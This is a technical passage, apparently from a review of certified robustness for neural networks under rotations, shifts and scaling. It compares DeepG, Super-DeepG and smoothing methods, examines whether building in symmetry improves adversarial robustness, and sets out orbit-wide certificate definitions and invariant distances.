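Suppose the range is 2 degrees, divided into four equal intervals, and the gap changes by at most 0.1 per degree. Every angle is then within 0.25 degrees of a midpoint. If the smallest gap at a midpoint is 0.01, the gap is at least 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015 everywhere, so lowering the line by 0.015 makes it a valid bound. The upper line works the same way. A standard verifier then propagates the lines through the network and checks that the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. Because the calculation includes the interpolation, blurring does not invalidate the proof.

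*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) made this much faster with Super-DeepG. In step 1, DeepG calls an optimisation program for every pixel. Super-DeepG instead uses the fact that the best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise one could raise it and reduce the gap. It tries each sample in turn and calculates the best slope through it with a formula. In step 3, it uses a fixed grid of intervals, whereas DeepG repeatedly splits the worst interval. A graphics card can then process all pixels at once.

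| Images | Rotation | Certified accuracy | Super-DeepG, per image | DeepG, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° | 98% | 0.4 s | 211 s |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 65% | 7.6 s | 2,390 s |
| TinyImageNet | up to 5° | 18% | 3.7 s | too large to run |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU. Each percentage is based on 100 test images. On MNIST, the method certified every image that the network classified correctly without rotation, and on CIFAR-10 it certified 65 of 74 such images. The TinyImageNet network had no special training for rotations.

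How finely the range of angles is split matters more than any other setting. On MNIST, Super-DeepG's certified accuracy was 86% with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces. FGV, a faster method that bounds each arithmetic operation separately, needs much smaller pieces. On the CIFAR-10 network, it never certified more than 23% of images, however small the pieces, although it matches Super-DeepG on networks trained for it.

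Camera movement is harder to certify than rotation within the image plane, because it also changes the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested a network that predicts for pilots whether the runway is visible. Only 16% of test images could be certified against camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% against turns of one degree. The network had no robustness training. On CIFAR-10, filling empty borders by repeating parts of the image gave better certified robustness than adding a border with a sharp edge.

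Interpolation causes a further problem in deployment. The earlier argument that a certificate for the received input also protects the unknown clean one assumes that distance is the same in both directions, which is not true for interpolated rotation. If software has rotated the clean image by 10 degrees, rotating the received image back produces a blurred copy of the clean image. A certificate for all rotations of the received image by up to 10 degrees may therefore not cover the clean one. These certificates are suitable for evaluating a network on clean test images, but a deployed system would need an additional allowance for the blur.

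### Smoothing over the angle

When smoothing uses random transformations as its noise, the certified radius is an angle or a shift instead of a pixel distance. For example, a smoothed classifier can rotate a point cloud in the plane by random angles from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and return the base model's most frequent label. Since successive rotations add their angles, rotating the input by t degrees only shifts the distribution of angles by t. The Gaussian formula therefore applies to the angle, and the label stays the same for all rotations below σ Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of that label under the random rotations. With σ = 20 degrees and p = 0.9, that is about 26 degrees.

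For images, the argument fails because rotating twice with interpolation does not give exactly the same result as rotating once by the total angle. To provide a guarantee anyway, TSS, a smoothing method from 2021, tests a dense set of angles, calculates how much the image can change between neighbouring ones, and requires the smoothed model to tolerate a pixel change of that size. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* points out that all such guarantees hold only for transformations chosen in advance.

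Equivariant-robustness with a positive ε covers camera noise on top of a rotation, which neither DeepG nor smoothing over the angle alone does. DeepG and angle smoothing also assume that the correct output stays the same when the image rotates. In object detection, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues name as their next step for runways, the predicted outline has to turn with the image instead.

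## Does building in symmetry make a network more robust?

An invariant network's certificate provably covers the inputs within its radius and all their transformed copies. The radius itself is not necessarily larger than an ordinary network's, because it depends on the data and on what the network learns, and experimental results are mixed on whether symmetry helps.

### A ceiling on the radius

Suppose an invariant classifier gives two inputs x and y different labels, with certified ℓ2 radii r and s. If the action is isometric, then

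r + s ≤ d̂(x, y),

where d̂ is the orbit distance. To see this, let gy be the transformed copy of y that is closest to x. By invariance, gy has the same label as y and the same radius s. If r + s were larger than the distance from x to gy, some point on the line between them would lie within both radii and need two labels.

For a classifier without the symmetry, the same argument gives only r + s ≤ d_in(x, y), which may be a weaker limit. Invariance can therefore bring opposite classes closer together and shrink their radii.

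An ordinary classifier can exceed the lower maximum radius that applies to invariant classifiers only if it gives some transformed copies the wrong label or a smaller radius. Suppose it labels every copy of every input correctly, and let r(x) be its smallest radius over all copies of x. Draw a ball of radius r(x) around each copy. Balls with different labels cannot overlap, and the group maps each ball to another with the same label. An invariant classifier can therefore use the same labels on these balls and any single label elsewhere, which gives it a radius of at least r(x) at x. If every orientation matters equally, requiring invariance does not reduce robustness in principle. It can reduce robustness when only one orientation matters, as in most image benchmarks, where objects are upright.

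### One bright pixel against one dark pixel

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two grey images (value 0), one with a single bright pixel (1) and the other with a single dark pixel (−1) in the same place. The images are 2 apart. The group consists of circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite edge. If a shift moves the dark pixel elsewhere, the images differ by 1 at each of two pixels, so their orbits are only √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. If both images have the same certified radius, invariance lowers the ceiling on that radius from 1 to 0.71.

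A linear classifier, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels, does much worse. Averaged over all shifts of an image, this sum is the same as if every pixel had the average weight, so unequal weights cannot widen the gap between the two classes. The best shift-invariant choice is to weight all d pixels equally, which means deciding by overall brightness. Each image then lies only 1/√d from the boundary, which is 1/28, or 0.036, for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

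A nonlinear classifier can avoid this collapse. One such classifier adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and classifies by the sign of the sum. Shifts do not change this sum, which is 1 for the bright-pixel image and −1 for the other. Its Lipschitz constant is √2, so both images have a radius of 1/√2 = 0.71, which equals the ceiling at any image size. Invariance alone reduces the radius by 29% here, and the linear boundary causes the rest of the loss.

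Trained networks may still learn the linear boundary. Singla and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with average pooling and no bias terms learns this boundary when trained on these two images. Real convolutional networks behaved the same way, with adversarial examples at a distance of about 1/√d. For a fully connected network, which has no built-in shift invariance, the distance was close to 1.

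However, the test favours the fully connected network because it uses only the two training images. In the infinitely wide case, this network classifies an image by the value of the one pixel that differed between them. An image with its bright pixel anywhere else lies exactly on the decision boundary and has a radius of zero.

### Evidence that invariance reduces robustness

To test the effect on real images, Singla and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in their circular padding, a border of pixels copied from the opposite edge. More padding makes such a network more shift-invariant. The share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% without padding to 98% with the most padding. The more invariant networks were less robust to PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that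 most increases the network's error. But padding also increases the number of positions over which the network averages, so the lower robustness could be due to average pooling rather than invariance.

The comparisons of larger networks are weaker evidence. AlexNet was both less shift-invariant and more robust than other ImageNet networks, but it also differs from them in many other ways.

Two artificial datasets show that the effect depends on the data. Each has two classes of 50 vectors with 2,000 entries, all at right angles to one another. The vectors in the first dataset point in random directions, while those in the second trace sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. On the random vectors, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. On the waves, the shift-invariant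 network did better, averaging 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the fully connected network.

The ceiling explains only part of this. Shifting a wave does not change its frequency, and waves of different frequencies stay at right angles, so the classes' orbits are as far apart as the original vectors. But for random vectors of length 1, the best shift only reduces the distance to the nearest example of the other class from 1.41 to about 1.34. The ceiling hardly falls, and both networks' robustness is far below it. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that the shifted copies of random vectors fill many more dimensions, which leaves less room for a linear boundary between the classes.

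Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks on images rotated at random over wider and wider ranges. As the range widened, both kinds of network became more stable under rotation and less stable under PGD attacks. For an ordinary network on MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from around 65% without rotations to 20% with rotations of up to 180 degrees. Over the same range, the average distance to the decision boundary, as estimated by another attack, fell from about 5 to below 4 (supplementary material). These comparisons vary the training data and not the architecture, so they show how learning more invariance affects robustness but don't isolate the effect of building it in.

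Kamath and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The table shows an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Adversarial training | Upright images | Upright images under attack | Randomly rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rotations | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| With rotations up to 180° | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
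| Rotations first, then a gradual increase in difficulty | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adding rotations lowered accuracy under attack by 12 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 25, so the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack rose from 56% to 60%. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, that share fell from 59% to 48%. A better training schedule recovers part of both accuracy losses (third row).

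These attacks also started from upright images. On randomly rotated images, the network trained without rotations is right only 33.1% of the time, even before an attack. The second network's accuracy hardly depends on orientation, so it probably keeps nearly 33% under attack on rotated images too. The second network is therefore probably more robust by the standard of equivariant-robustness, which allows a rotation as well as a perturbation. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar pattern. Its best combined training method was less robust than specialised models except when the attack combined pixel changes with rotations and translations.

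Kamath and colleagues support the trade-off with a theorem about an artificial dataset. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features, which together reveal the label almost every time. The symmetry rearranges only the weak features, and an attacker can reverse what they indicate. If s is a classifier's accuracy on rearranged inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

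1 − s(1 − p)/p.

The two accuracies therefore cannot both exceed p. The theorem shows that a classifier cannot use the weak features and remain robust. It does not show that invariance makes a classifier fragile, because a classifier that uses only the strong feature is exactly invariant and reaches p on both accuracies.

### Evidence that equivariant layers help

The earliest positive result is for attacks that rotate or shift the image. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with one that had the same number of parameters but was equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. Rotations of up to 10 degrees fooled the ordinary network on 77.9% of the images it had classified correctly, and the equivariant one on 52.1%. Shifts of up to 3 pixels fooled them on 88.8% and 66.5%,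 respectively.

Exact symmetry cannot explain these gains, because equivariance to quarter turns guarantees nothing about a 10-degree rotation. The equivariant network also made fewer errors without an attack (6.1%, compared with 8.9%), so it may have learned better features. On MNIST, a network designed to be equivariant to every angle was more vulnerable than the ordinary one: 4.8% of rotation attacks on it succeeded, compared with 1.2% on the ordinary network.

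Dumont and colleagues found that building in symmetry did not significantly improve robustness to attacks that change pixel values. Two standard attacks completely fooled almost all of their networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites only their result on geometric attacks.

Wang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025. They added layers equivariant to quarter turns, to changes of scale, or to both, alongside ordinary convolutions. None of the networks had adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, with a perturbation limit of 0.01 per pixel, accuracy under PGD was:

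- 2.5% for the ordinary network
- 21.3% with scale-equivariant layers
- 24.7% with rotation-equivariant layers
- 29.6% with both

They also built a ten-layer network for CIFAR-10 in which every convolution was rotation-equivariant. At a perturbation limit of 0.03, or about eight grey levels out of 255, it kept 52.4% accuracy under PGD. An ordinary network with adversarial training kept 54.0%.

That would be remarkable for a network trained without attacked images. Kamath and colleagues' ordinary network, trained without attacks or rotations, had 0.05% accuracy under PGD at almost the same limit. The comparison is rough because the networks and attack settings differ.

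The benefit was also inconsistent within the study. When Wang and colleagues attacked images that already had blur, noise or other corruptions, the network with both kinds of equivariant layers averaged 3.0% accuracy at a limit of 0.01, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% for the network with only rotation-equivariant layers. Placing the equivariant layers one after another instead of side by side reduced accuracy to almost zero under PGD at larger limits.

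All of these accuracies come from two attacks that follow the network's gradients, PGD and its single-step relative FGSM. Both can fail because of gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes as gradients that are not useful for finding adversarial examples that do exist. There is no evidence that masking occurred here, but gradient-free attacks would be an obvious check.

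### What the 2025 theorems prove

Wang and colleagues also claim that equivariance gives tighter certified robustness. They use the margin radius described earlier, but define L as the largest gradient of the margin itself in the region around the input, so the radius is m/L, without the factor √2.

Their first theorem shows that, for a symmetry that preserves lengths, the margin's gradient has the same size at every point of an orbit, and so the radius is the same at every point too. The theorem does not show that this radius is larger than an ordinary network's. The shift-invariant linear classifier in the pixel example satisfies the theorem, since its gradient is the same everywhere, but its radius at the training images is 28 times smaller than the fully connected network's.

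The proof also ends by wrongly equating the largest gradient in a region around the orbit with the gradient at the single point x. The rotation-invariant score ‖x‖² − 1, whose sign decides the label, is a counterexample. Its gradient at the origin is zero, which would imply an infinite certified radius there, but the label flips at a distance of 1.

The second theorem states that the network's gradient changes much less when the input moves along its orbit than when it moves away from it. But according to its proof, symmetry puts no limit on the change away from the orbit, which is the direction in which pixel attacks move the input. For quarter turns, the orbit of an image has at most four separate members, so there is no direction along the orbit and every small perturbation leads away from it.

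Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first theorem does not cover the scale-equivariant layers either, because resizing an image does not preserve lengths. They suggest that averaging over several scales smooths the gradients, but they give no bound.

### CLEVER estimates a bound

For the value of L, Wang and colleagues refer to CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. CLEVER draws batches of random points near the input, computes the size of the margin's gradient at each point, and records the largest in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these values and uses the upper end of that distribution as L.

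This method works on large networks, but the resulting L can be too small. Suppose the input is a single number and the margin is 1 at the clean input, 0. As the input increases, the margin falls with a slope of 0.1, except between 0.500 and 0.501, where it drops by 2, so the label flips just after 0.5. If CLEVER samples 500 points between −1 and 1, there is a 78% chance that none falls in that interval. Every sampled gradient then has magnitude 0.1 and, judging by the score, the label would appear safe throughout the sampled range.

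Goodfellow (2018) made this objection soon after CLEVER appeared, writing in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking makes the problem worse. For example, if a network first rounds its input to a few levels, its output jumps between levels but has zero gradient almost everywhere.

The follow-up paper *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method samples many random points, so it is likely to escape regions with masked gradients. It treats rounding and other non-differentiable layers as a separate case. The reply may be right for many networks, but being likely to escape these regions is not enough for a certificate.

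Wang and colleagues report no CLEVER scores, so their experiments do not show even an estimated increase in the radius. Researchers could use randomized smoothing to compare certified radii with and without the equivariant layers. A search of preprints since mid-2025 found no such test and no reply to the paper.

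## Should a certificate cover one prediction or the whole orbit of predictions?

The definition of equivariant-robustness allows the perturbed input to appear in any pose but keeps the clean input in its original pose. If the model is exactly equivariant and the group acts isometrically on inputs and outputs, the clean input's pose makes no difference, because a certificate for one pose holds at the same radius for all the others. The pose matters when the model is only approximately equivariant or the group action changes distances.

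Scaling is a simple action that changes distances. Suppose the correct label depends only on an input's direction, as when multiplying an image by a positive number changes its brightness but not its content. The action-induced distance from x to x′ is the smallest distance between x and any positive multiple of x′. If the clean input is x = (1, 0) and x′ = (3, 4), the closest multiple of x′ is (0.36, 0.48), at a distance of 0.8. If (3, 4) is the clean input instead, the closest multiple of (1, 0) is (3, 0), at a distance of 4.

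The distance also violates the triangle inequality. The distance from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0) is zero because the two are multiples of each other, and the distance from (0.1, 0) to (3, 4) is 0.08. But the distance from (1, 0) to (3, 4) is 0.8.

### Transforming both inputs

Schuchardt and colleagues discuss actions like this in an appendix. They consider transforming the clean input as well, which gives the two-sided distance

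min over g and h in G of d_in(hx, gx′).

For an isometric action, this equals the one-sided distance used so far. For other actions it can be smaller, and then it is no longer the largest function that meets their requirements. The one-sided distance remains the largest such function even for scaling, because their uniqueness proof never uses isometry.

We can, however, justify the two-sided distance by also requiring the new distance to be symmetric. If transforming x′ never changes the distance, transforming x cannot change it either, because we can swap the two inputs, transform, and swap back. The distance therefore cannot exceed d_in(hx, gx′) for any g and h. When d_in is itself symmetric, the two-sided distance is the largest function that satisfies all these conditions.

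Also requiring the triangle inequality can lower the distance further. The result is the natural pseudometric on orbits that *Alexandrov geometry* (2019) describes, the largest one for which the distance between two orbits never exceeds the distance between any two inputs taken from them. For scaling, both the two-sided distance and this pseudometric are zero for every pair of inputs, because shrinking both inputs brings them arbitrarily close. A user who wants a nonzero distance for scaling must therefore accept an asymmetric one or replace d_in.

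The appendix then gives an alternative definition of robustness:

d_out(h⁻¹f(hx), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ δ for every g and h in G and every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε.

An orbit-wide certificate requires robustness for the whole set of predictions f(hx), where h ranges over the group, not just for f(x). Schuchardt and colleagues consider this requirement "arguably not as good of a generalization" of classic robustness, and ask anyone who certifies it to state explicitly that they are doing so.

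The constraint in this formula does not match the two-sided distance because it admits only perturbed inputs within ε of x itself. An input within ε in the two-sided distance may instead be near another copy hx. For isometric actions, the two sets are the same once we include all transformed copies. For scaling, the formula covers only a small ball and its multiples, while every input is within ε in the two-sided distance.

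### Three guarantees and how they relate

There are therefore three guarantees to tell apart.

| Guarantee | Clean predictions | Perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | f(x) | Within ε of x, then transformed |
| B | f(hx) for every h, transformed back | Within ε of x, then transformed |
| C | f(hx) for every h | Within ε of hx, then transformed |

Guarantee A is equivariant-robustness, and B is the formula from the appendix. Guarantee C gives every copy of the clean input its own ball:

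d_out(f(hx), g⁻¹f(gz)) ≤ δ for every g and h in G and every z with d_in(hx, z) ≤ ε.

C requires A to hold at every copy of x. All three reduce to classic robustness when the group contains only the identity. The paper does not compare them, but their definitions imply the following relations.

Both B and C imply A, since h can be the identity. A with tolerance δ also implies B with tolerance 2δ. Applying A to the unperturbed input x and the group element h shows that h⁻¹f(hx) is within δ of f(x). By A again, g⁻¹f(gx′) is also within δ of f(x), so h⁻¹f(hx) and g⁻¹f(gx′) are at most 2δ apart.

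The factor of 2 can be necessary. Suppose a model predicts that a molecule has energy 10.0 in its recorded orientation, while its predictions for other orientations range from 9.9 to 10.1. With no perturbation, A holds at a tolerance of 0.1, but B holds only at 0.2 or more. For class labels, A and B are the same guarantee because the tolerance is zero and stays zero when doubled.

They are also the same for any exactly equivariant model, even if the action is not isometric, because h⁻¹f(hx) then equals f(x). The objection that B covers a whole set of predictions therefore matters in practice only for models that lack exact equivariance and have continuous outputs.

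Guarantee C relates to B through isometry. Suppose the group acts isometrically on both inputs and outputs. Every z within ε of hx has the form hx′ for some x′ within ε of x. Applying h⁻¹ to both predictions in C leaves their distance unchanged and turns the condition into

d_out(h⁻¹f(hx), k⁻¹f(kx′)) ≤ δ, with k = gh.

As g runs through the whole group, so does k, so this is guarantee B. Isometry therefore makes B and C equivalent for every model, and all three guarantees are equivalent if the model is also equivariant.

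If the model is equivariant but the group actions are not isometric, we can bound how much the guarantee weakens. Let K be the largest factor by which a group element can multiply the distance between two inputs, and let M be the same for outputs. If A holds with budget ε and tolerance δ, then C holds with budget ε/K and tolerance Mδ. For any group element h, h⁻¹ takes any z within ε/K of hx to a point within ε of x. By A, the predictions at h⁻¹z and x differ by at most δ. Applying h to both gives the predictions at z and hx, by equivariance, and these differ by at most Mδ. Isometric actions have K = M = 1, so C holds with the same budget and tolerance as A.

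### Rotation with a budget for each coordinate

Rotations preserve the ℓ2 distance but not the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. Attackers and sensors often have ℓ∞ limits. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) justifies such limits for images on the grounds that a change smaller than the precision of the pixels, such as 1/255 of their range, should not alter the true class.

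Suppose an alarm reports whether an object is within 1.03 metres of a sensor at the origin. The correct answer depends only on the object's distance from the sensor, so the task is invariant to rotation. Assume that the model computes distance exactly from the coordinates it receives, and that the only error is in measuring those two coordinates.

For an object at (1, 0), the label can change only if some coordinate is off by at least 29.6 millimetres, because the point (1.0296, 0.0296) is 1.03 metres from the origin. An object at (0.707, 0.707) is also 1 metre from the origin, but equal errors in its two coordinates can move it directly outwards, so errors of 21.2 millimetres are enough to change the label.

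Guarantee A at (1, 0) therefore holds for budgets up to 29.6 millimetres, but C holds for no more than 21.2. The factor K is √2 in the plane and √d in d dimensions, since a vector with d equal entries can be rotated to lie along one axis. For a point cloud in space, d is 3 because a rotation mixes only the three coordinates of each point. Covering every pose therefore reduces the budget by at most a factor of 1.73, even though a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates.

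The example also shows that the order of the errors and the rotation matters. Guarantee A covers measurement errors at (1, 0) followed by a rotation of the readings. In practice, the object moves before the sensor measures it, so the errors come after the rotation, which is the case guarantee C covers. The order doesn't matter for isometric actions, because transforming a perturbation along with the input doesn't change its size.

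### Scaling

For scaling, no fixed budget ε > 0 works for every copy of an input. Suppose a classifier depends only on the input's direction, and the nearest class boundary is 20 degrees from x. If x has norm 1, its distance to the boundary is sin 20° = 0.34. At a tenth of the brightness, the same input has norm 0.1 and is 0.034 from the boundary. So for any ε > 0, a sufficiently faint copy of x is within ε of the boundary.

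Guarantee C is therefore impossible at any positive budget for every scale-invariant classifier that uses more than one label. The factor K is infinite because scaling can multiply a distance by any number. A certificate in the two-sided distance would also be impossible, because a ball of any radius would contain all inputs.

Guarantee A remains possible. When x has norm 1, a radius of 0.34 covers the ball around x and all positive multiples of its points, which together fill a cone of 20 degrees around the direction of x. When x has norm 0.1, a radius of 0.034 covers the same cone, so the two certificates cover the same inputs even though their reported radii differ by a factor of ten.

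The asymmetry causes a problem in deployment because the user sees only the received input. Suppose an attacker perturbs a clean image by 0.03 and then makes it ten times brighter, which increases the perturbation to 0.3. To conclude that the clean image would have had the same label, the user needs a certificate at radius 0.3 around the received image, not 0.03. If the attacker can choose the brightness, no fixed radius in the original distance is enough.

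A model's output can also scale with the scene, as when it predicts the path of an object. Guarantee A compares predictions after undoing the scaling, so it measures errors at the size of the clean scene. If the tolerance is 1 centimetre and the scene in use is 100 times larger than the clean one, the predicted path may be off by a metre without violating the guarantee.

Whether scaling is a symmetry depends on the task. In their 2022 experiments, Schuchardt and Günnemann treated enlarging a point cloud as an attack that counts toward the perturbation budget, rather than as a symmetry exempt from it. This makes sense when size distinguishes the classes, as with a full-size car and a toy car of the same shape.

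### Which guarantee to ask for

The main argument for A is that it matches the classic definition of robustness as a property of one prediction for one input. A test set contains particular inputs, and A gives a yes-or-no answer for each. A is also the weakest of the three guarantees, so it is the easiest to prove.

But the argument for ignoring the pose of the perturbed input also applies to the clean input. If an input and its transformed copies are the same object, whether a molecule's prediction counts as robust should not depend on the orientation in which the molecule is stored, but under A it can. In the energy example, the prediction of 10.0 is robust at a tolerance of 0.1. If the molecule were stored in the orientation with prediction 10.1, the same model would fail at that tolerance, because another orientation gives 9.9.

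For a model with a known equivariance error, B requires only a slightly larger tolerance than A. As shown earlier, if the classic tolerance is δ and the equivariance error is at most η near x, then A holds with tolerance δ + η. B holds with tolerance δ + 2η, because the clean prediction may also be off by up to η. The extra η seems acceptable when inputs arrive in arbitrary poses.

Guarantee C is the right choice when errors occur after the transformation, as with the alarm, but it is the hardest to attain. A continuous group produces infinitely many copies, which can't be certified one at a time, so a proof has to use the model's equivariance or bound how much its behaviour changes between poses. For an equivariant model, the certified radius may have to shrink by a factor of K, and if K is infinite, the user has to choose a different distance.

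A guarantee that a model performs the same in every orientation has limited value if the model performs poorly. *Certified World Models* (2026) gives an example using world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop. In a toy experiment with 24-point clouds whose simulated motion was exactly rotation-equivariant, an equivariant model with 17,000 parameters had a certificate for rotated configurations. An ordinary network with 124,000 parameters had no such certificate, but its relative squared error within the training range was 0.19 to 0.27, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the equivariant model. The paper claims no accuracy advantage for the equivariant model in three dimensions and suggests that it was too small.

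Schuchardt and colleagues expect non-isometric actions to matter little in practice, because rotations, translations, reflections and permutations usually preserve the distances people use. They do preserve the ℓ2 distance used in all their point cloud and molecule experiments. This is less true in image research, where ℓ∞ budgets and scaling are both common. For example, Wang and colleagues combine a general ℓp budget with scale-equivariant layers.

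### Choosing a distance that the group preserves

Replacing d_in with an invariant distance removes the conflict between the guarantees at its source, at least on the input side. For scaling, we can divide the size of the perturbation by the norm of the clean input:

d_rel(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖.

Multiplying both inputs by the same number leaves this relative distance unchanged. In the example above, the boundary is at a relative distance of 0.34 from every copy of x, so one budget works for the whole orbit. If we align x′ with x by scaling, the distance becomes the sine of the angle between them, or 1 if the angle is 90 degrees or more. This aligned distance is symmetric, even though d_rel is not.

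The relative budget does not protect faint inputs against noise of a fixed size. Sensor noise of 0.05 has a relative size of 0.05 at norm 1 but 0.5 at norm 0.1, which exceeds the radius of 0.34. No choice of distance can change this, since the noise can move a faint input across the boundary.

Randomized smoothing needs a similar adjustment. Gaussian noise of fixed strength breaks scale invariance because it overwhelms faint inputs and hardly affects bright ones. We can instead divide each input by its norm before smoothing. A certified radius of 0.64 then covers every input whose direction is less than 37 degrees from that of x, at any brightness, since unit vectors 37 degrees apart are separated by a distance of about 0.64.

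Schuchardt and colleagues do something similar by scaling each ModelNet40 cloud to fit inside a sphere of radius 1, so their budgets are relative to the size of the object. But these budgets apply to the rescaled cloud, and an attacker who alters the raw scan could also change the scaling by moving the farthest point.

**Averaging over a compact group.** Rotations, reflections and permutations form compact groups, meaning roughly that their elements do not run off to infinity as scaling factors do. If a compact group acts linearly, we can make any inner product invariant by averaging it over the group:

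⟨x, y⟩_new = the average over all g in G of ⟨gx, gy⟩.

Transforming x and y by the same group element only reorders the terms of the average, so the new lengths and distances do not change.

For example, suppose an input consists of readings from two identical sensors, the first in half-metres and the second in metres. Swapping the sensors requires converting the units, so it takes (a, b) to (2b, a/2). This action is not isometric, because it takes (0, 1) to (2, 0) and doubles its length. Averaging the squared length over the two group elements gives

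½(a² + b² + 4b² + a²/4) = 0.625a² + 2.5b².

The swap leaves this expression unchanged, and the expression assigns a change of one metre the same length in either reading. The averaging therefore produces the unit conversion without using any information about units.

Smoothing a model in the new distance requires noise that matches that distance, so here the standard deviation for the first reading should be twice that for the second. Equal noise in both coordinates would break the symmetry in this case, although anisotropic noise is usually what breaks a symmetry.

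Averaging an inner product always produces a Euclidean type of distance. For a budget of another kind, we can take the largest value over the group instead:

d_max(x, x′) = max over g in G of d_in(gx, gx′).

This is invariant for the same reason. For the ℓ∞ distance and rotations of a point cloud, it gives the largest distance that any single point moves, because some rotation aligns that point's displacement with an axis. In the alarm example, the radius in this distance is exactly 30 millimetres in every direction. If each of the sensor's coordinates is accurate to 21.2 millimetres, its total error is at most √2 times that, or just under 30 millimetres, so it stays within the radius.

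The group of scalings is not compact, and the average and maximum over it are both infinite. An invariant distance may still exist, such as the angle between two vectors. *A note on properly discontinuous actions* (2023) collects theorems that guarantee an invariant distance for every proper action, under mild conditions on the space. In a proper action, the group elements that map some point of a given compact region back into that region form a compact set. Scaling acts properly on nonzero vectors. For example, only factors between ½ and 2 map any point of the ring between norms 1 and 2 back into the ring.

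The theorems do not apply once we include the zero vector. No ordinary distance can then be invariant, because the zero vector would have to be equally far from x and from every multiple of x, even multiples that shrink towards zero. For nonzero vectors, a suitable distance combines the angle between two inputs with the difference between the logarithms of their norms. The theorems prove only that some invariant distance exists, so the user must still judge whether it measures harmful changes sensibly.

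### What time warping shows about the choice

Statisticians faced the same problem when comparing curves such as children's growth records, where similar growth spurts occur at different ages. A time warp stretches some parts of the time axis and compresses others. Warps form a group, but applying the same warp to two curves can change the ℓ2 distance between them, because stretching the part where they differ gives that difference more weight.

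Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric*, point out that warping only one curve gives a distance that depends on which curve we warp. Warping both makes the problem degenerate. For instance, if two curves start at the same value, we can make the distance as small as we like by stretching their starts over nearly the whole time interval. Adding the two one-sided distances restores symmetry but still does not give a proper distance.

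Warping only one of two curves can still hide real differences between them. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (2015) considers two aligned bell-shaped curves that differ only in height. A flexible warp reduces their ℓ2 distance from 0.500 to 0.024 by compressing the time interval in which the heights differ. A certificate with a budget of 0.03, measured after such an alignment, could therefore require the same prediction for both curves, even if peak height matters for the task.

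Srivastava and colleagues fix this by replacing each curve with its slope divided by the square root of the slope's size, then taking the ℓ2 distance between the results. If q is the transformed curve, a warp γ turns it into q(γ(t)) √γ′(t). Squaring the difference between two such curves produces the factor γ′(t) needed for a change of variables in the integral, so applying the same warp to both curves leaves the distance unchanged. *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data* (2025) still uses this distance to align curves.

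This distance would, however, be a poor way to bound sensor noise. Because it depends on slopes, constant shifts don't affect it, but small, rapid ripples change it a lot. Suppose we add a sine wave with amplitude 0.01 and 100 cycles to a straight line that rises from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance between the two curves is only 0.007. Their invariant distance is about 1.4 even after the best warp, while the original line is only 1 away from a flat curve. A certificate in this distance that covered such harmless ripples would also have to cover the flat curve, which has lost the whole trend.

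A good invariant distance must therefore also be small for the noise that a model should withstand, which is why Schuchardt and colleagues placed the second requirement on d̂.

### What a certificate should state

A single radius leaves out much of what a user needs to know about a certificate. A complete statement would include:

- **The clean predictions it covers.** These may be the prediction at x alone or the predictions at every copy of x. If the correct answer is itself a set, the comparison needs a further change.
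- **The group and its actions.** The statement should describe how the group acts on inputs and outputs, and whether the model is exactly equivariant or has a proven bound on its equivariance error.
- **The input distance and budget, with units.** If the group does not preserve the distance, the user also needs to know whether the perturbation comes before or after the transformation.
- **The output distance and tolerance.** If the group changes output distances, the statement should specify the pose in which the tolerance applies.
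- **The failure probability.** It may apply to one pose or to all poses together.

The output distance needs care when a model predicts numbers. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that papers define robustness consistently for classifiers, but that the definition for continuous outputs varies with the application. For instance, the average radius of 0.210 in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* is hard to interpret without the tolerance of 10 degrees, and it applies to the orientations in the test set.

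Certifying 360 orientations separately, each with a failure probability of 0.001, can raise the chance that at least one certificate is wrong to as much as 0.36. A single run on an equivariant smoothed model covers all orientations with a total failure probability of 0.001, because the remaining steps of the argument are exact and add no further chance of failure.

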